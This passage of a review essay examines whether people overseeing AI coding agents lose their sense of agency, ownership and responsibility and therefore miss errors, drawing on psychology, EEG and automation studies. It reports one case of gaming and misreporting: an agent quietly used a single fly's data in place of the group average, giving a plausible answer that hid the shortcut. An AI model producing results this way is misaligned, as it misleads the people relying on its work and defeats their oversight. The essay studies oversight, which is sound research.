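Here *a* is the assistant's effect on ownership, and *b* is the change in felt responsibility associated with each extra point of ownership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant lowers ownership by 1.5 points and that each point of ownership is associated with 0.4 more points of responsibility. The indirect effect is then −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. If felt responsibility fell by 0.6 points in total, the direct effect is zero and the mediation is full.

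If people felt less responsible because they felt less ownership, someone who used the assistant but still felt that the text was theirs should feel as responsible as someone who wrote it by hand. But the experiment varied only whether people had the assistant and did not separately vary their sense of ownership. People may instead have felt less ownership because they felt less responsible, or both feelings may have dropped because they had done less of the writing.

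A better test would keep the assistant the same and vary how much people contribute. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, a 2025 study of interfaces for writing with AI, comes close to this. People felt more ownership of the resulting stories when they wrote longer prompts. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, people also felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor, and more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand than when the software did so automatically.

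Experiments on other kinds of work have also found that people feel less ownership when AI helps them. Freise and Moritz (2026), in *Support Or Substitution*, found that two forms of ChatGPT help improved people's performance on a problem-solving task but reduced their sense of ownership. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students three short programming tasks and either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Among the 55 students analysed, those given ChatGPT regarded an average of 45% of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81% for those given web search.

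The lower figure may partly reflect accurate reporting, since ChatGPT had written some of the code and students could say so without feeling any distance from their work. But they also knew the work less well, which fits the finding by Rose and colleagues about people who use an assistant. They scored higher on the tasks than the students without ChatGPT (89% against 69%) but lower on a recall test 48 hours later (39% against 52%).

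Different parts of ownership weaken at different points as an AI takes over. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had developers work with a coding assistant at three levels of autonomy. Developers felt less possession of the code with each increase in autonomy, but their identification with it held steady from low to medium autonomy and dropped only when the assistant wrote everything. At that point, they attributed ownership and responsibility mainly to the AI, yet they were still as willing to accept accountability for code in live products. A single question such as "is this yours?" would have missed these differences.

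### Students who built whole applications with agents

The closest evidence on real agents comes from a university course in Latin America. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with AI coding agents. The students had to follow a method in which the person is in charge of a written specification and the agent turns it into code.

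Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs and 48% disagreed. The median student claimed half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code, and had read 30% of what the agent wrote before committing it to the project. Most said they could not change the code without the agent. Still, 52% felt responsible for its defects, including six students who could not have fixed them alone.

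Agents had committed 69% of the specifications, which weakens the students' claim to the ideas. One student felt that the code was theirs because they had the ideas, chose the technologies and tried to guide the AI. This student claimed 70% of the ideas and none of the code, and hadn't read any of the code. An agent had committed every specification in the project. The student may well have had the ideas first and let the agent write them up, but we can't tell from the specifications.

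Students who had read more of the agent's code reported more ownership (a correlation of 0.43). Reading may strengthen ownership, but students may also read more carefully when they already feel the code is theirs. Confident programmers also reported more ownership, so confidence could explain both the reading and the ownership. The agent's share of the recorded changes was unrelated to ownership, but that share varied little because nearly every team had delegated most of the code.

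Comparing the two students in each pair avoids some of these problems because both worked on the same application. In 10 of the 14 pairs that Pinto and colleagues could compare, the student who had submitted more of the changes felt more ownership of the code. But the students who had submitted more did not know the code significantly better than their partners. If larger samples show the same pattern, directing an agent can make people feel that its work is theirs without improving their ability to check it.

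The students' sense of ownership was low, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the agents lowered it. The deadline and the 100,000-line target probably contributed. Several students said the pressure had stopped them from reviewing the code, and one described the project as slipping out of their control.

Professionals describe a similar division between ideas and execution. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) examines teams that describe the software they want and let an AI write it. Team members attributed ownership to whoever had set the goal and guided the work, and saw responsibility as a human duty. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares four developers who all assign ownership of the outcome to the human. One of them, Armin Ronacher, treats every line as his own responsibility, while another admits to no longer reading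 much code. These are principles about how developers ought to work, and someone can hold them without feeling like the author of any particular line.

### Who made the decision?

If people base their ownership on ideas and decisions, it matters whether the decisions are still theirs. Kong calls the experience of forming and committing to a decision "decision-level agency", and argues that people can have it without moving. On this view, deciding is itself something people do, because the brain selects an intention, commits to it and can still revise or withhold it. Generative AI can intervene at this stage, before there is any action to automate.

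Suppose a developer asks an agent what to do about a slow database, and the agent suggests deleting old records. The developer agrees and types the command. The developer performed the action and caused the outcome, but the idea came from the agent. If the developer had thought of the deletion and let the agent run it, the decision would have been theirs, but the agent would have performed the action. Asking only "did you cause the deletion?" might get the same answer in both cases.

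Experiments give the proposal some support. In the autopilot study by Berberian and colleagues, people felt less agency when they copied the machine's heading than when they chose one, although they turned the same wheel. In the ghost game, choosing the direction raised people's ratings but had no measurable effect on binding. However, both sets of ratings were about causing the movement, and neither team asked whether the decision felt like the person's own.

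A direct test would vary who makes the decision separately from who carries it out. People would either write a plan themselves or accept one from an AI, and then either they or the AI would carry it out. They would rate whether the decision was theirs, whether they performed the action and whether they caused the outcome. If Kong is right, accepting the AI's plan should lower the first rating even when people carry out the plan themselves, but having the AI carry out a person's own plan should not change that rating. If all three ratings always rose and fell together, there would be little reason to treat decisions as a separate level.

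The plans would have to be equally good, or people might disown the worse ones. The experimenters could arrange this by giving each person in the AI condition a plan written by someone in the other condition and presenting it as the AI's. They could also return a few days later with a mixture of plans and ask people which ones they had thought of. People might then claim the AI's plans as their own or fail to recognize plans they had written. A rating at the time couldn't detect these mistakes, because people who have just watched an AI write a plan know where it came from.

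Sense of agency over decisions is harder to measure without asking people about it. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on technology that assists thinking and found no objective measure of agency over such assisted thinking. They then analysed brain recordings from 27 people who played a risk-taking card game with and without what they believed was AI help, and found differences in two frequency bands that other researchers have linked to agency. This is a reasonable start, but believing they had help could also have changed the players' attention or effort, and either might alter the same brain activity.

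### From seconds to hours

Researchers can't use binding to measure how people feel about most of an agent's work. Caspar and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that changes in the sense of agency no longer produce measurable changes in perceived time when the consequence follows the action by more than about four seconds. A coding agent may run for hours. Nobody has shown that the missing or weaker binding for a ghost's movement, half a second after a spoken word, is related to how a developer feels about an agent's work on a database hours later.

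Participants in the laboratory tasks watched every step, but someone overseeing a long run may not know that a particular command ran until they read a log or something breaks. They cannot have felt that they were causing it at the time. They can only judge afterwards whether it was their doing, and that judgement may depend heavily on whether the command followed from something they had asked for.

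Questionnaires about ownership can cover these longer periods, and their results are the best reason to expect that overseers feel less ownership. But the controlled experiments mostly involved short tasks with an assistant, and the study of students with agents had no comparison group. Students and people writing stories also have different reasons to care about their work than an employee whose job is to supervise an agent. Such an employee may never have expected the code to feel like theirs.

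Researchers could directly study what overseeing an agent feels like by interrupting developers at random moments during a long run. Each time, they would pick one of the agent's recent actions and ask whether the developer had decided on it and whether they felt they had caused it. The sample would include actions the developer had specified, actions they had only approved, and actions the agent had taken without their knowledge. Asking about the same actions the next day, once the developer knows which ones caused trouble, would show whether people disown the failures and still claim the successes.

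## Does a weaker sense of agency make overseers less vigilant?

There is little direct evidence that a weaker sense of agency makes overseers less vigilant, though two findings fit the hypothesis. People's brains respond less strongly to an outcome when they feel less control over it, but this finding comes from games in which nobody had to spot an error. People who supervise an autopilot also let their minds wander more than people who make the same decisions themselves, but the experiment that found this did not measure agency.

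### From feeling less in control to missing errors

The hypothesis relies on the idea that people pay less attention to events they don't feel they control. Pagliari and colleagues add that people remember things better if they felt agency over them, and that the sense of agency is associated with motivation and willingness to make an effort. A developer who doesn't feel they are changing the database might therefore look less closely at what each command does, remember less about earlier commands and put less effort into checking the next.

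Pagliari and colleagues draw some examples from driving. In one study, a monitoring system got the drivers of an automated car to hold the wheel and watch the road, but they still failed to stop it from hitting an obstacle. In another, drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. A weaker sense of agency could explain both results, but so could the belief that the car would brake by itself.

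Much of the evidence concerns outcome monitoring, which is related to but distinct from vigilance. Suppose the developer approves a command and the screen reports that it has removed one table. Outcome monitoring is how closely the developer, or the developer's brain, tracks that result. Vigilance would help the developer notice, before approving the command, that it names the wrong table. Someone could react weakly to results and still read every command carefully.

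### Weaker brain responses to outcomes

The best evidence that agency and outcome monitoring fall together comes from games with a second player. In *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record people's brain activity while they played either alone or with another player who could act in their place. People had the same control over the outcomes of their actions in both cases, but they reported less control when the other player could have acted. They also showed a smaller feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp about a quarter of a second after someone learns a result.

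The brain response matters because people might feel as much control as usual and then report less of it in their ratings to excuse a bad result. The response occurs before the rating scale appears, so an excuse made up at that point could not shrink it.

In a follow-up study, *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) had people play much the same balloon game that Ciardo and colleagues later used with the Cozmo robot. Participants arrived in pairs, and one of each pair played inside a brain scanner. They thought they were playing together, but each was playing with a program. The analysis covered 20 people and included only the trials on which they had stopped the balloon themselves. They rated their control over the outcome 0.54 points lower on a scale from 1 to 8 when the other player could have acted (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95).

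While people decided when to stop the balloon, the other player's presence increased activity in several brain regions, including two associated with thinking about other people's minds. People rated their control lower on trials when one of these two, the precuneus, was more active.

None of this shows that a weaker sense of agency causes weaker outcome monitoring. Beyer and colleagues propose that having to consider another player makes a decision harder, and that this difficulty reduces both the sense of agency and outcome monitoring. The two would then fall together even if neither affected the other. Restoring people's sense of agency without making the decision easier might not improve their monitoring.

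El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, found a similar pattern in a gambling task. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain. People felt less responsible when they gambled in a team, and their brains responded less to the outcome about 200 ms after it appeared. However, they reported how responsible they felt, which can differ from how much they felt they had caused the outcome.

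Involving other people in a task doesn't always weaken the brain's response to feedback. In *Internal control beliefs and reference frame concurrently impact early performance monitoring ERPs*, a 2018 EEG study, feedback that compared participants' results with other people's produced, if anything, stronger brain responses than feedback that didn't. The researchers suggest that responses may weaken only when another player is taking part at the same time. An AI agent working on the developer's database would meet that condition, and people do rate their control lower when they work beside a robot partner, so an agent could plausibly weaken the developer's response to outcomes. But players in these games could see the outcomes, whereas an overseer has to find a mistake before reacting to it.

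### Watching a machine make mistakes

Most of the experiments covered by the review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* found that when people watch a machine make an error, their brains show at least one of the two responses typical of watching another person make a mistake. But Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, describe an earlier experiment in which one of these responses was smaller when a system made the error than when a human did. Participants may have felt less empathy for the system or trusted it more. Losing control to the machine probably doesn't explain the difference, since they were only watching in both cases.

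In the 2022 study, Somon and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 18 people supervising a simulated aircraft that steered around obstacles. The display showed which way the aircraft was about to turn, then froze until the person judged whether the choice was correct. Each person judged 300 manoeuvres over two days, and 40% of them were wrong.

Participants' sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale during a session, and their boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Yet they judged about 98% of the manoeuvres correctly, and their accuracy did not fall significantly over the session. Their brains' immediate response to the simulator's choices differed between errors and correct choices, and it showed no measurable change either. Only rhythmic brain activity in two frequency bands declined.

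Bored and drowsy overseers can evidently stay accurate, at least when errors are common and the overseers have to judge every action before the task can continue. An approval prompt also makes the developer respond, but they can press the key without reading or judging the command. The EEG analysis left out the few manoeuvres that people misjudged, so it cannot show what happens in the brain when an overseer misses an error.

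### Wandering minds

When overseers don't have to judge each action, their minds can wander. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) reviewed the research on this and proposed that mind wandering is closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem. The same team then tested whether automation increases mind wandering.

In *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 17 people spent 45 minutes guiding a drone around obstacles and, on another day, 45 minutes supervising an autopilot that did it for them. In the manual session, they clicked a button to turn left or right and another to return to the original path. In the automated session, they clicked twice to acknowledge the autopilot's decisions, so the number of clicks was about the same. About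 every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about what they had been thinking.

In almost half of their answers across both sessions, people said they had been thinking about something unrelated to the task. Mind wandering was significantly more frequent in the second half of the automated session than in the first, but did not change significantly over the manual session.

Gouraud and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have become complacent because the autopilot made no errors until late in the session. Or they may have felt less agency because they were only acknowledging the autopilot's decisions, and this may have reduced their motivation. The experiment did not measure agency, and the researchers say further work needs to separate the two explanations.

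The timing seems to favour complacency over lost agency as the explanation. From the first obstacle, people were acknowledging decisions instead of making them, so any immediate effect of lost agency should have appeared early. Complacency would take longer to develop, because people could only learn from experience that the autopilot did not need them. But a weaker sense of agency might also reduce motivation gradually.

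The team's next experiment, reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), did not support the complacency explanation. Sixteen people supervised the same kind of autopilot in two sessions of about 50 minutes. It steered towards another obstacle on 27 of 67 occasions in one session and on 5 of 67 in the other. People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9. But their minds did not wander significantly more when they supervised it, and their trust did not predict how often their minds wandered. In both sessions combined, the share of answers reporting unrelated thoughts rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

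Gouraud and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency could explain why reliability made no difference. Both sessions were automated, so people may have felt equally little agency in each. The data fit this explanation, but boredom would explain the result just as well, since the task was deliberately boring. Sixteen people is also a small sample for ruling out an effect of trust, and novices may need more than an hour to become complacent.

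It is also unclear how much mind wandering affected performance. People caught about 23 of the 27 errors in the unreliable session and between 4 and 5 of the 5 in the reliable one. (The paper attaches these figures to the opposite sessions, but the reliable one had only five errors to catch.) An orange circle warned people of each collision, so they didn't have to work out that the autopilot had chosen badly. None of the missed collisions happened shortly before one of the questions, so the experiment can't show whether mind wandering caused the misses.

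While people's minds wandered, their pupils were slightly smaller and they blinked more often, which is some evidence that they took in less from the screen. Gouraud and colleagues also cite driving studies in which people reacted more slowly to unexpected events during mind wandering. So mind wandering probably makes overseers less vigilant, but neither experiment shows whether a weaker sense of agency makes their minds wander.

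### Two ways to miss more faults

An overseer who misses more faults may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to act on a suspicion. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signals from noise, provides a separate measure of each.

Suppose that every command an AI agent proposes looks suspicious to the developer to some degree. Faulty commands look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious a command has to look before the developer blocks it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then:

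share of faults caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of safe commands blocked = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. A criterion of zero is neutral. With a higher criterion, often called "stricter", the developer demands more evidence before blocking a command and so lets more commands through.

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 commands, of which 100 are faulty. In the last row, the developer has the same sensitivity and criterion as in the first but approves 40% of the commands without reading them.

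| Overseer | Faults caught | Safe commands blocked | Faults missed (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 9,900) | All commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 | 83% |
| Stricter criterion (d′ = 2, c = 1) | 50% | 2% | 50 | 225 | 97% |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 31 | 3,055 | 69% |
| Baseline, but 40% approved unread | 50% | 10% | 50 | 943 | 90% |

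Pagliari and colleagues propose that a weaker sense of agency makes people process events less thoroughly. If so, it should lower overseers' sensitivity. They would be worse at telling faults from safe commands, so they would miss more faults and block more safe commands. But if people who feel less agency think "this is the agent's business, not mine", they should become more reluctant to step in. This stricter criterion would make them miss more faults but block *fewer* safe commands.

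A loss of agency could also make people stop looking some of the time, as in the last row. An analyst who saw only this developer's overall rates would calculate a d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion of about 0.65. The developer would seem less perceptive and more reluctant to intervene, although neither is true when they read a command. Researchers can detect these lapses by tracking people's eyes or by recording how long each command stays on the screen before the person approves it.

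A test of the hypothesis therefore needs to measure how often overseers block safe actions as well as how many faults they miss. In the table, a stricter criterion and unread approvals both leave 50 faults uncaught, but overseers block about four times as many safe commands in the case of unread approvals.

### Causes that need no change in agency

The signal-detection measures show how an overseer is failing but don't identify the cause. Each of the patterns above could arise without any change in the sense of agency.

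Overseers may become less vigilant because attention declines over time. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. His participants had no part in producing the signals, so they had little agency to lose. A similar decline during a long shift supervising a machine therefore doesn't need to be explained by a weaker sense of agency.

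The rarity of faults can have a large effect by itself. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible:

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Here *p* is the share of commands that are faulty. Suppose that 1% are faulty and that wrongly blocking a safe command is as bad as missing a faulty one. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. An overseer who follows it catches only 10% of the faults. This is still the right policy under these assumptions, because a neutral criterion would mean blocking 1,571 safe commands to catch 84 faulty ones. The neutral criterion becomes the best one only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, though missing a command that deletes a table the company needs may well be worse than that.

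Trust in a reliable system can be warranted in much the same way. If one command in 1,000 is faulty and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, the developer has to spend more than eight hours checking to have a good chance of finding one fault. If the worst possible result is a badly named file, it would be sensible to skip most of the checks.

Complacency is trust that goes beyond what the system's record and the stakes justify. It seems to be common in aviation. Gouraud and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis of reports to NASA's aviation safety database, which found that in 77% of the incidents, over-reliance on automation had probably led to a failure of vigilance. To show that an overseer is complacent, researchers have to work out how much checking the situation calls for and show that the overseer did less. Missed faults alone don't prove complacency, because even someone who checks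 as often as they should will miss some.

Overseers can become less vigilant when they have so little to do that they get bored, or so much that they have no attention to spare. In the first mind-wandering experiment, people rated the workload of the automated session at 4.9 out of 20, compared with 6.7 for the manual one. This difference could explain at least part of the difference in mind wandering.

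Workload is an especially hard alternative explanation to rule out because it may also affect agency. When Zanatto and colleagues gave people more letters to remember, binding weakened in the condition where a computer told them when to act. A busy overseer might therefore feel less agency and miss more errors, even if neither causes the other.

A newer study, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), may help separate some of these causes. It uses eye movements to distinguish between people who have disengaged from a supervisory task and people whose vigilance has dropped. The agency hypothesis is mainly about disengagement. If the eye-movement patterns hold up in other tasks, researchers could check whether people who feel less agency show the pattern for disengagement or the one for reduced vigilance.

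### Measuring agency and missed faults together

No published experiment appears to have measured both people's sense of agency and how well they detect a machine's failures, in a way that separates the effect of agency from other explanations. In their 2022 review, Pagliari and colleagues still described the sense of agency as a "potential mediator" of the out-of-the-loop problem. Ueda and colleagues describe the loss of agency as a proposed cause.

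The closest recent work is about attention in general. *Sense of agency modulates contextual learning in visual search* (2026) tested how agency affects contextual cueing, which is people's ability to find a target faster in a layout they have seen before. In the first experiment, limiting people's control over the display changed how much they benefited from repeated layouts. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have changed how smoothly the trials ran and how well people could predict their timing. In the second experiment, the benefit differed between sessions, but people's ratings of agency did not. So a manipulation meant to influence agency can affect learning without measurably changing how much agency people report.

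A better test could vary overseers' sense of agency by letting only some of them choose the agent's plan. All participants would first study two plans for tidying a database and answer questions to show that they understood both. Half would then choose a plan, and each of the others would get the plan that one of the choosers had picked. An AI agent would carry out the plan, and participants would approve or block each of its 400 commands, 20 of which would be faulty. Everyone would be told the agent's true error rate.

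After each block of commands, participants would rate their sense of agency, their trust in the agent and their workload. The experimenters would also record how long people looked at each command. If the hypothesis is right, the choosers should report more agency and tell faulty commands from safe ones more accurately, with no difference in trust or workload. If they report more agency but detect no more faults, the result would count against the hypothesis. If they detect more faults without reporting more agency, something else about choosing must have helped.

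Choosing a plan might also make people more interested in it, so the experiment would be more convincing alongside another that raised the sense of agency in an unrelated way. The second experiment could use hidden arrows that make it easier to choose between the "approve" and "block" keys, as in the experiments described by Chambon and colleagues. The arrows would have to point to each key equally often for safe and faulty commands, so that they didn't reveal the correct response. If two such different methods both raised agency and detection, a shared side effect would be an unlikely explanation.

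The experiment would also have to be large. With 20 faults per person and a true detection rate of 84%, chance alone gives each person's score a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Most experiments in this field have had 15 to 40 participants, which might be enough to detect a drop from 84% to 50% but not one from 84% to 80%. A small drop would still matter to a company whose agents run millions of commands.

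### Supervising AI agents at work

We know from real work how often people approve what an agent proposes, but much less about what they miss. The overseer with the stricter criterion in the table would approve 97% of commands, the same share that Anthropic reported for users of Claude Code, and would catch half of the faults. Someone who rejected 3% of commands at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate but catch only about 3% of the faults. To tell the two apart, we would need to know which commands were faulty.

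Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single requests, so they were not approving everything by reflex. They may pay more attention to plans because plans involve decisions they regard as their own, which would fit the agency hypothesis. But a plan also covers more than a single command does, so it is more likely to contain something the user wants to change.

Less is known about how much effort people put into reviewing. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to let it run and interrupt when something looks unusual, which works only if they can spot it in time. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes this as a move towards managing outcomes and constraints instead of individual steps, and links it to a loss of human oversight. In the course that Pinto and colleagues studied, many students committed code they had mostly not read, but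 they had a tight deadline, and people at a company with a slower schedule might read more carefully.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives the most detailed recent account of missed errors. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies.

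The agent's answer was within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

The scientists could not have caught this error by checking the answer more vigilantly, because the output contained almost no evidence of it. In signal-detection terms, anyone who looked only at the output had a sensitivity of about zero. The scientists needed a reason to examine the agent's method and enough time to do it. So when an overseer misses an error, the cause may be a lack of visible evidence rather than inattention or a weak sense of agency.

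Other errors in the same laboratory would be visible only to someone who knew what to check. In another task, the agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in alternation. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when it mixes up programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

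Checking an agent's steps can also take far longer than reading its answer. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. A person could answer this question with a list and a map. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which an overseer would need about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

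Passi and Singh argue that overseers can step in effectively only if they know enough about the system, see enough of what it does and have enough control over it. They also think that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. The second mind-wandering experiment supports this weakly at best, since people's minds wandered about as much with the unreliable autopilot. But an orange circle marked that autopilot's errors, whereas nothing marks the error when an agent substitutes one fly for many. Their report is based on close observation of a small number of cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often overseers miss errors like these.

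Such data rarely include a measure of agency. Anthropic's approval figures record what users clicked, not whether they felt the agent's actions were their own. Passi and Singh studied what makes oversight possible but did not ask whether people who felt less like the cause of an agent's work checked it less. The survey by Pinto and colleagues comes closest, because it compared students' sense of ownership of the code with how much of it they had read. But it did not test whether students who felt the code was theirs found more of its defects.

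## Do overseers feel less responsible, and does that change what they do?

Overseers who do not feel that they control a machine's work may still check it carefully because they feel responsible for it. Automation could weaken this safeguard if it reduced their feeling of responsibility as well as their sense of agency.

People report feeling less responsible when an order or a machine leaves them no real choice, and military cadets reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them. But people who imagine working with an AI accept more of the responsibility for a mistake than people who imagine working with a colleague. People also cheat more when they can give a machine a vague instruction than when they have to do the cheating themselves, though nobody has shown that a weaker sense of agency causes this.

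### Acting under orders

Much of the evidence linking agency to responsibility comes from experiments on obedience. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) tested women in pairs. One woman could press either of two keys, one that harmed her partner and earned her five pence, and one that did neither. The harm was a loss of five pence in some pairs and a painful electric shock in others. The women later swapped roles, so each knew what the harm was like.

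In the free-choice condition, the woman at the keyboard chose which key to press. In the coercive condition, an experimenter stood next to her and told her which one. Either key produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 ms later, and she estimated the delay.

Women gave longer time estimates under orders than with a free choice, which suggests weaker binding. In the first experiment, with 58 women in the analysis, the averages were 437 ms under orders and 370 ms with a free choice. In the second, which had 20 women and used only electric shocks, they were 425 and 366 ms. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a passive condition, in which the experimenter pushed the woman's finger down.

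After the second experiment, the women rated how responsible they had felt in each condition:

| What happened | Average rating of responsibility |
|---|---|
| She chose whether to give a shock | 87% |
| She pressed a key freely, and only a tone followed | 56% |
| She pressed the key the experimenter ordered her to press | 35% |
| The experimenter pushed her finger down, and only a tone followed | 18% |

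Orders therefore lowered both binding and felt responsibility. But the ratings also depended on the stakes. Women felt much more responsible when they could choose to hurt someone than when they freely produced a harmless tone, although their interval estimates in these two conditions did not differ significantly. With 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in binding. Even so, people seem to base their ratings on more than whether an action felt like theirs. In the team's 2018 study, commanders' responsibility ratings also changed with the situation while their binding stayed flat.

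Orders also affected outcome monitoring. About a tenth of a second after the tone began, the brain's electrical response to it was smaller when participants followed orders than when they chose freely, even though the tones were identical and equally predictable in both conditions.

People differ in how much an order reduces their sense of agency. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) scanned people's brains during a similar task. They found that people with more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain's midline, had a stronger sense of agency under coercion. Ratings of responsibility showed a similar association. This is consistent with agency and responsibility having a common source, but a correlation with activity in one region cannot show that either depends on the other.

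An approval prompt constrains a developer less than an order does, because the developer can refuse. These experiments apply more directly to workplaces where the rules require staff to accept whatever the machine recommends.

### Cadets, officers and privates

Soldiers routinely follow orders, so their sense of agency might be lower even when nobody is commanding them. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) repeated the shock experiment with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium and 39 civilian students, all men. The civilians again showed weaker binding under orders. About half the pairs received orders before the free choice, which addresses a concern about the first 2016 experiment, where the free choice always came first.

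The cadets' binding was about the same in both conditions, and the Bayes factor of 0.26 was evidence against a difference. Caspar and colleagues concluded that the cadets had a weak sense of agency even when they could choose freely, and attributed this to life in a hierarchy. But the team tested the cadets at the very beginning of their training, when the army had had little time to change them. The cadets were also about three years younger than the students, though the team found no personality trait that explained the result.

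A second study compared 28 new first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets and the privates had both served for about five years. Senior cadets showed stronger binding when they chose freely than when they followed orders, as civilians do, but the other two groups did not. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training restores the sense of agency because it teaches people to be accountable for their own actions and those of the troops they command.

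If they are right, employers might be able to train overseers in the same way. But the study compared different men at one point in time, and the senior cadets differed from the privates in much more than their training. For instance, the senior cadets had master's degrees, whereas privates need only an elementary school certificate. In the free-choice condition, the difference between senior and first-year cadets was not statistically significant (p = .078). The researchers also standardised each man's estimates against his own average, which works well for detecting whether orders changed his estimates but poorly for comparing the general level of agency in two groups.

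A simpler explanation, that cadets with little sense of agency tended to drop out before becoming senior, seems unlikely. Caspar and colleagues found that the first-year cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

The brain recordings complicate the idea that people monitor outcomes less closely because they feel less agency. First-year cadets' brains responded less to the tone under orders, although their binding did not change. Senior cadets' binding weakened under orders, but their brains' response to the tone did not. If a loss of agency directly reduced outcome monitoring, the two measures should have fallen together within each group.

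The study cannot show whether a strong sense of agency helps people to resist a bad order, because hardly anyone disobeyed.

### When an AI advises on an attack

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to AI oversight in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Cadets played drone operators and decided whether to launch an attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only one of the three trial types posed a moral problem. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

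In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced what the cadets decided. They also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Since the conservative AI also had this effect, the cadets were probably not just blaming the machine for attacks it had encouraged.

Salatino and colleagues inferred the cadets' implicit sense of agency from an indirect measure, which was higher in the morally difficult trials than in the others. Responsibility, however, fell when an AI was present. We would not expect this pattern if AI support reduced responsibility by weakening the feeling of agency. It fits better with the idea that cadets *judged* themselves less responsible because they had received advice.

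Human advice may influence decisions about as much as a robot's. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then made a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives, after which their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths. About 49% of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human. Nearly all of these cadets changed it again when the assistant recommended protecting civilians. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked to reconsider.

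AI support also seems to matter less when people can see the answer for themselves. In shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre, an AI that analysed images did not significantly influence people's choices in simple battlefield situations. The cadets in the study by Salatino and colleagues were influenced by AI in the morally difficult trials, where the right answer was presumably less obvious.

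### When only one button works

An interface can limit an overseer's choices more than advice does. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied this with 274 people who monitored an autonomous delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then showed six possible actions, and people had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

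A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. People could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions, depending on their group. The AI always left the correct action available on the first nine drone flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. People then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

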